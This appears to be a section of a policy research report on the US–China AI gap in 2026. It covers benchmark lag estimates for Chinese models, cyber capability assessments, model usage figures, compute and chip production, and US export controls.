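### A shorter lag in 2026

The lags below are for the main Chinese releases of 2026. They draw on CAISI's V4 Pro results and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), and on the two analyses of Artificial Analysis scores. The cybersecurity estimates include those in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Epoch AI's estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

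| Chinese model | General ability, CAISI | General ability, Artificial Analysis scores | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | 8 months | 2.2 months | UK AISI: 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | 6 months | 3.4 months | CAISI: 4 months; UK AISI: 4 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3 (July) | No estimate | 95 days | No estimate in months |
| GLM-5.3 (tested by October) | No estimate | No estimate | Epoch AI: 6 to 7 months |
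| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October) | No estimate | 64 days when its weights came out; 93 days on 3 December | No estimate |

Estimates of the gap in general ability depend more on the measure used than on the models compared, but most of the evidence suggests that the lag has shortened since 2025. UK AISI measured a lag of six to ten months in cybersecurity through most of 2025. Epoch AI calculated in May that the best open-weight models, which are mostly a stand-in for the best Chinese ones, had been four months behind on average since January.

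Over the same months, Epoch's average score gap was eight points, compared with nine between the best American and Chinese models at the end of 2025. The time lag had roughly halved while the score gap had barely changed, most likely because American models were gaining points faster, so each point of difference took less time to cover. China was keeping pace with this faster progress but wasn't catching up.

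Z.ai, the Beijing company that makes GLM-5.2, placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But CAISI, an outside tester, found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, where it scored 42%, about the same as V4 Pro. GLM-5.2 matched the best American models in mathematics, though by then the math tests were too easy to show differences between them.

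### Kimi K3: first in one ranking, far behind in another

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, and for a few days China seemed to have caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). K3 also placed above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's general text ranking. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* notes that GPT-5.6 Sol had come out only seven days before K3, and Fable 5 only 37 days before, but warns against taking the benchmark results at face value.

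A week later the British and American testing bodies published a joint assessment of K3's cybersecurity skills. K3 scored 32% on a benchmark of 41 tasks. The top American models averaged 76%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 did improve on GLM-5.2, which had scored 24% and reached step 11, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

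The two testing bodies called these results preliminary, and they estimated K3's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark. They also tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, so the public could not have got the same performance from them. But neither caveat seems likely to account for a difference of 44 percentage points.

Both results can be correct. Arena voters judge whether they like a model's output, which for a web page depends a good deal on appearance. Completing a long sequence of technical steps is a different skill, and one early mistake can ruin the attempt. There are also doubts about Arena itself. Stanford HAI cites researchers who argue that companies can test several variants of a model there, and that training on Arena-style data improves results on Arena-derived tests. On the Artificial Analysis index Raschka used, which covers several kinds of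 task, K3 was about three months behind when its weights came out.

K3's success also revived an argument about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, through millions of exchanges. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers distillation as one way companies with far less computing power might stay close to the leaders.

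If the accusation is true, Chinese models' scores may overstate their ability, because a model can learn to imitate a stronger one on common kinds of question without becoming as good at unusual ones. The weaker results on private tests are consistent with this, but they are equally consistent with training for public benchmarks. Distillation would also make the lag a poor guide to what Chinese companies could do without American models to learn from. However, a user who gets a correct answer from K3 has little reason to care how it learned to give one, and which country's models are better depends on what they can do.

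### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the position in December 2026

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came closer to the leading American model on a broad measure than K3 had. When it became available on 23 October, Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on 58 and above Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, all on 53. The programmer Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no open-weight model had previously scored so high relative to the frontier.

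Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index that month (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174 points on the index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

Raschka, who writes about language models, compared the two countries' models again on 3 December, using an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. Fable 5.2 scored 368 points and K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag had been 52 days when K3.1 Pro launched in October and 64 days when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. It kept growing because no better Chinese open-weight model came out.

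China still led in open-weight models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 on the same index, and Raschka estimated that it was about three months behind K3.1 Pro. Estimates based on open-weight models may overstate how far China trails the United States, because China's best model is not always open-weight. In March, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview was ten points above the best open-weight model on Arena.

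Cybersecurity scores may become a less reliable guide to general ability. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to exploit software flaws before releasing its weights. A low cybersecurity score for K3.1 Pro would therefore partly reflect a safety decision. That decision doesn't explain K3's poor results in July or the gap of six to seven months that Barry estimated from a Z.ai model.

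American models were still ahead at the end of 2026 by every measure, but estimates of their lead vary. For general ability, a fair estimate based on the Artificial Analysis index is about three months. The lead is probably longer on unfamiliar or lengthy tasks, where CAISI's results for the spring and early summer suggested six to eight months. However, CAISI's published estimates of general ability do not cover the two latest Kimi models. Schmidt's October estimate of about six months is within the range of these estimates.

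All these figures describe models the public can use. As Raschka points out, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies, the true American lead is larger than any of these estimates. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, and public benchmarks cannot show which country is holding back more.

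## Is China on course to dominate the AI industries by 2030?

China is probably not on course to dominate the AI industries by 2030, if that means having most of the revenue, chips or computing power. It already has the most popular open-weight models and could well keep that lead, and it may come to lead in using AI in factories. By official figures, it has already passed the AIDP's industry-size target for 2030, but that target doesn't compare China with other countries.

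Schmidt never defined "the industries of AI". One could judge dominance by revenue, share of users, control of chips and compute, or the use of AI in manufacturing, and a country could lead by one of these measures but not by another. For example, a company that gives its models away may have many users but little income, and a country can run its factories on AI that depends on foreign chips.

### A 2030 target met early

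China Daily's *AI industry surpasses 1.2t yuan in '25* (2026) reports an estimate from a research institute under the industry ministry that China's AI industry exceeded 1.2 trillion yuan ($177 billion) in 2025, up 40% in a year. That is three times the AIDP's 2025 target for the core industry and already above its 2030 target of 1 trillion yuan. Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) reports that a ministry official, Wei Wei, said in December 2026 that the "core" industry had passed 1.2 trillion yuan and included more than 6,600 companies.

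These two figures are hard to reconcile, because an industry still growing at 40% a year would have reached about 1.7 trillion yuan by the end of 2026. Growth may have slowed sharply, Wei may have been repeating the figure for 2025, or the institute may have counted more than the core industry.

The 2020 target of 150 billion yuan is harder to check, because Xinhua gives no earlier figure. Growth from 150 billion in 2020 to 1.2 trillion in 2025 would have required about 52% a year, faster than the institute's rate for 2025. Most likely the industry was already well above its target in 2020, or officials later widened the definition.

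The definition matters because the AIDP's 2025 target for "related industries" was about twelve times its target for the core, and Xinhua doesn't explain what counts as core. Wei also mentioned shipments of more than 100 million "intelligent terminals", such as AI-powered phones and computers, in the first half of 2026. If statisticians counted the full value of such devices at, say, 3,000 yuan each, they would add 600 billion yuan a year, half the reported total.

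Even so, China met the 2025 target unless more than two thirds of the 1.2 trillion falls outside the plan's original definition. If more than a sixth does, China is currently short of the 2030 target. But it has four years left, and even if only half of the 2025 total was core, growth of 11% a year would be enough to reach the target.

China could meet the target without dominating, since the American industry could grow faster. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest $650 billion in 2026 (Chan, 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*). That is more than three times the reported size of China's core AI industry, although investment is not the same as an industry's output.

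### Many users, less revenue

The best evidence that China is on course is the use of its models. OpenRouter, a service that passes programmers' requests to many AI models, counts its traffic in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In the week to 22 November 2026, six of its nine most used models were Chinese. They handled 111 trillion tokens, 53% of OpenRouter's total, while the three American models in the top nine handled 19 trillion. A year earlier, only one Chinese model had made the top nine, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

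Chinese open models also lead in downloads. In *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, 龙 reported in July that they account for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, and have passed American ones, according to the site's own figures. Developers also build on them. Chan notes that Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which Airbnb's chief executive called fast, capable and inexpensive.

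Price explains much of this. In July Anthropic charged from $5 to $50 per million tokens of output, depending on the model, and the bank UBS estimated that about 60% of companies were limiting their AI spending in some way. Many have turned to "model routing", sending difficult work to an expensive model and simple work to a cheap one, which is often Chinese.

But OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. Yicai Global points out that OpenRouter's figures leave out the AI companies' own services, the large cloud platforms and consumer apps. OpenRouter's users can switch between models easily, so they are probably more sensitive to price than most customers. Download counts are also an imperfect measure of use, because downloads are free and one person may download a model many times or never use it.

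American models also do better where users spend more. The largest category of spending on OpenRouter is writing software, where Claude Opus 5.5 accounted for 22% and Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%. These figures appear in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (2026), an article on a Chinese state news site that otherwise celebrates China's lead. Dan Wang, who studies China's economy, writes in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* that American labs can make far more revenue, and that they use it to hire talented engineers from around the world, including China.

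If this continues, China could have most of the world's AI traffic in 2030 and a much smaller share of its AI revenue.

### Factories, electricity and research

China's manufacturing base is a more lasting advantage than low prices, which competitors can match. Wei said that over 30% of major manufacturers were using AI and Chinese companies had developed more than 400 models of humanoid robot. The number of models is weak evidence of how useful the robots are. Production figures are better evidence, and the Chinese company Unitree said it made over 5,000 humanoids in 2025.

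Chan thinks American firms may struggle to match China at mass-producing robots, because China already makes batteries, sensors, and motorized electronic products that share suppliers with robotics. He thinks American companies lead in software, with Tesla and Google's Waymo ahead in self-driving cars and Google DeepMind among the leaders in models that control robots. China could therefore dominate robot manufacturing while American companies supply some of the best software.

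Electricity is another strength. Tian and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, argue that China's huge buildout of power plants could help it narrow the gap with the United States. But the extra electricity helps only if China has chips to use it. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, estimate that by the end of 2026 American data centers will have a capacity of 56 gigawatts and Chinese ones over 24, which gives the United States about 2.3 times as much. The American lead in AI compute is much larger, roughly sevenfold by Wang's estimate. Data centers also do ordinary computing, which explains part of the difference between the two ratios, but the difference suggests that China gets far less AI compute from each gigawatt.

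China is also strong in research. Chan says Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at the NeurIPS conference in 2022. But some of them work in the United States, and Wang says they go there for higher pay and better access to compute. ChinAI Archive's *The Plan* credits China with substantial progress in patent filings since 2017, but still lists fundamental research and advanced chips among the country's difficulties. Patents and papers are a weak guide to which country will dominate an industry, since China led in journal papers for years while its language models were well behind.

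### The shortage of compute

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI sites in China and has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 7% figure is an Epoch AI estimate from November 2026, and *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) explains it in detail.

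Cottier and Bye began with satellite images. AI chips give off a lot of heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units on a roof indicate how much power the computers inside can use. Four buildings had dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 megawatts. They then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips would fill the buildings, and concluded that about 113,000 were running.

To compare these chips with American ones, Cottier and Bye converted them into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip from 2022. They estimated that Horinger has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has about 14 times that estimate, and even the top of the range would be only about 12% of its capacity. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger than Horinger, but Cottier and Bye found none close to the size of Colossus 2.

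Comparing single sites could mislead if China spread its chips over many smaller sites. Epoch AI's production estimates, given below, avoid this problem and show an even wider gap.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 produced | 4.5 million sold |
| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total compute of 2026 chips, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed of a leading chip, in quadrillions of low-precision operations per second | 2 (Ascend 950) | 13.5 (B300) |
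| Memory bandwidth of the same chips, in terabytes per second | 4 (950DT version) | 8 |
| Approximate price | $20,000 (assumed) | $40,000 |

Huawei will thus produce under 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. By Chan's figures, Huawei accounts for about half of China's domestic AI chip sales. If China's other chipmakers together matched its output, the total would still be below 8% of Nvidia's, and Nvidia isn't the only American chip designer.

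Huawei's chips look more competitive per dollar. At the assumed price, Huawei's 950DT moves as much data per dollar as Nvidia's B300, which matters when a model is generating text. Huawei also links more chips into one machine, with 384 in its CloudMatrix system compared with 72 in Nvidia's equivalent. Epoch AI considers this Huawei's most competitive area, though Nvidia's more mature software probably widens the gap in practice.

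High-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data, is the main limit on Huawei's production. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its compute output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. As Chinese memory production grows, Huawei's slower processors will limit its compute output more than memory does. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

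China also has less money to spend on AI. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to Chan. Beijing has larger ambitions. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports $532 billion of planned investment in computing over five years, but that is still less than the four American companies planned to spend in 2026.

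### Could the United States withhold anything?

In 2017 Schmidt thought AI had no equivalent of the fissile material needed for nuclear weapons. Advanced chips have turned out to be the closest equivalent. They are hard to make, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits.

American export controls restrict China's access to both advanced AI chips and the machines used to make them. From October 2022 companies needed a federal licence to ship the most advanced AI chips to China, and the government refused by default. Other restrictions keep EUV machines out of China and stop Huawei from using TSMC, the leading Taiwanese manufacturer, to make its chips. In December 2025 President Trump loosened the rules, allowing Nvidia to sell its H200, a powerful but older chip, to approved Chinese buyers. The Commerce Department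 now reviews such sales case by case.

Restricted Nvidia chips worth $10 billion reached China despite US export controls, according to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (Pensalwar, 2026). Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries, because a rule on shipping hardware doesn't cover using it over the internet. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore company, supplied Chinese firms with computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia.

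In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close this gap. Data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China now need a licence for the advanced chips they use, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American-owned buyers. It is too new to have shown any effect.

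There is good evidence that the controls have limited Chinese hardware. Without EUV machines, China's largest chip manufacturer, SMIC, fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as TSMC. Huawei's Ascend 950 even appears to have less raw computing power (about 0.5 H100-equivalents) than its previous chip, the 910C (0.76). Many of the 910C's processors reportedly came from TSMC, and Huawei probably made the 950's processors smaller because large ones made by SMIC are more often defective.

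How much this slowed Chinese AI models is less certain. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that the controls substantially slowed China's progress, but that they affect the whole industry more than any single training run. A lab can collect enough chips to train one good model while the country lacks the chips to run many experiments or serve many customers. This would explain how China's models can be only months behind with about a seventh of the compute. But Chinese companies would have spent less than American ones even without the controls, so the controls did not cause the entire compute gap.

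Estimates of the effect of selling China more chips suggest that the export controls still matter. Three million H200s shipped in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations report *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that with chips of the H200's generation, Chinese labs could build training clusters as capable as American ones for about 50% more money, which a government determined to catch up might well pay. The institute also expects that such sales would do little to slow China's efforts to make its own chips.

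### Shortage as a spur

The strongest criticism of the controls is that they made Chinese labs better at working with less computing power. Chan describes several of the methods. A "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it needs less computing than its size suggests. DeepSeek developed a form of sparse attention, which reduces the work of relating each token to the rest of a long text, and Z.ai adopted it. Moonshot built Kimi K2 Thinking to store its parameters as four-bit numbers, which makes it cheaper to run. American labs also pursue efficiency, but Chan argues that it has been a necessity for Chinese ones.

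These methods help explain the low prices that made Chinese models popular, so the controls may have reduced China's AI capability somewhat but also brought it some customers. The methods don't give China a lasting advantage over the United States, because Chinese labs publish many of them and an American lab that adopts them still has several times as many chips.

The controls also gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, and by 2025 Chinese companies had 41%. China had wanted a leading semiconductor industry since at least 2014, but Chan believes the controls made that goal far more urgent. He expects them to slow Chinese AI in the near term and possibly speed up Chinese chipmaking later.

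DeepSeek shows how far the shift to domestic chips has gone. Hart reports that the company plans to install 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a new data center in Inner Mongolia. That would be half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, but only about 80,000 H100-equivalents, roughly as much as Horinger has now.

Training a leading model on Chinese chips is harder than running one. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether DeepSeek trained V4 on Huawei hardware. It also examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If Meituan's claim is true, Chinese hardware can already support very large training runs, though the number of parameters doesn't show how good the model is.

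Schmidt was right that the United States could not withhold the knowledge of how to build AI, and Chinese labs now contribute to it. But he was wrong, or at least too pessimistic, about hardware. Huawei's main plan for overcoming its manufacturing limits is to stack layers of circuits, and its first AI chip built this way is not due until 2030. Even if export controls strengthen China's chip industry, most of the benefit will probably come too late for Schmidt's 2030 date.

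### Are the two countries running different races?

Chan argues that comparing the best models misses what China is trying to do. He thinks Chinese policymakers are less interested in artificial general intelligence than in spreading AI through manufacturing, health care, science and public services. The AIDP had this aim in 2017, and so does the more recent "AI Plus" programme.

The argument makes economic sense. A general-purpose technology such as electricity creates most of its value where people use it, so the country that invents it may not be the one that gains most. Many tasks in a factory or a call centre do not need the world's best model, and a model that is three months behind but costs a fraction as much is the better choice for them. A country that adopts such a model quickly could gain more than one that is still improving the most advanced models. Pensalwar claims that American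 businesses are already adopting AI more slowly than China.

Still, China's priorities are partly forced on it. Chan himself attributes them to scarce compute and capital as well as policy, and notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk about building general intelligence. With more chips, they might race to build it as American companies are doing.

The main reply is that the lead in compute may eventually decide who leads in everything else. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has nine times China's AI compute and considers this a more important advantage than a few months' lead in models. As AI systems become able to do research, a country with more compute can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once, and so make faster progress. It can also run more AI workers throughout its economy.

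Anthropic makes a similar case for protecting the American compute lead. It describes a 2028 scenario in which China catches up with or overtakes the United States because the US failed to protect that lead. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and would benefit from the policies it recommends. Parrack's argument also depends on how well AI can replace human workers. Research or manufacturing may face limits that more computing can't remove, such as the time it takes to build a factory.

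But the reply has force even if AI never automates research, because running AI also takes chips. China doesn't have enough compute to run AI in every factory, hospital and office. Efficient models let it do more with the chips it has, but American models are becoming more efficient too, and China's are probably not nine times as efficient.

Open-weight models offer China a partial way around this, since foreign users can run them on their own hardware. An American company that runs Qwen on Nvidia chips adds to China's share of users without using any Chinese compute. That company pays Nvidia for the chips but may pay Alibaba nothing.
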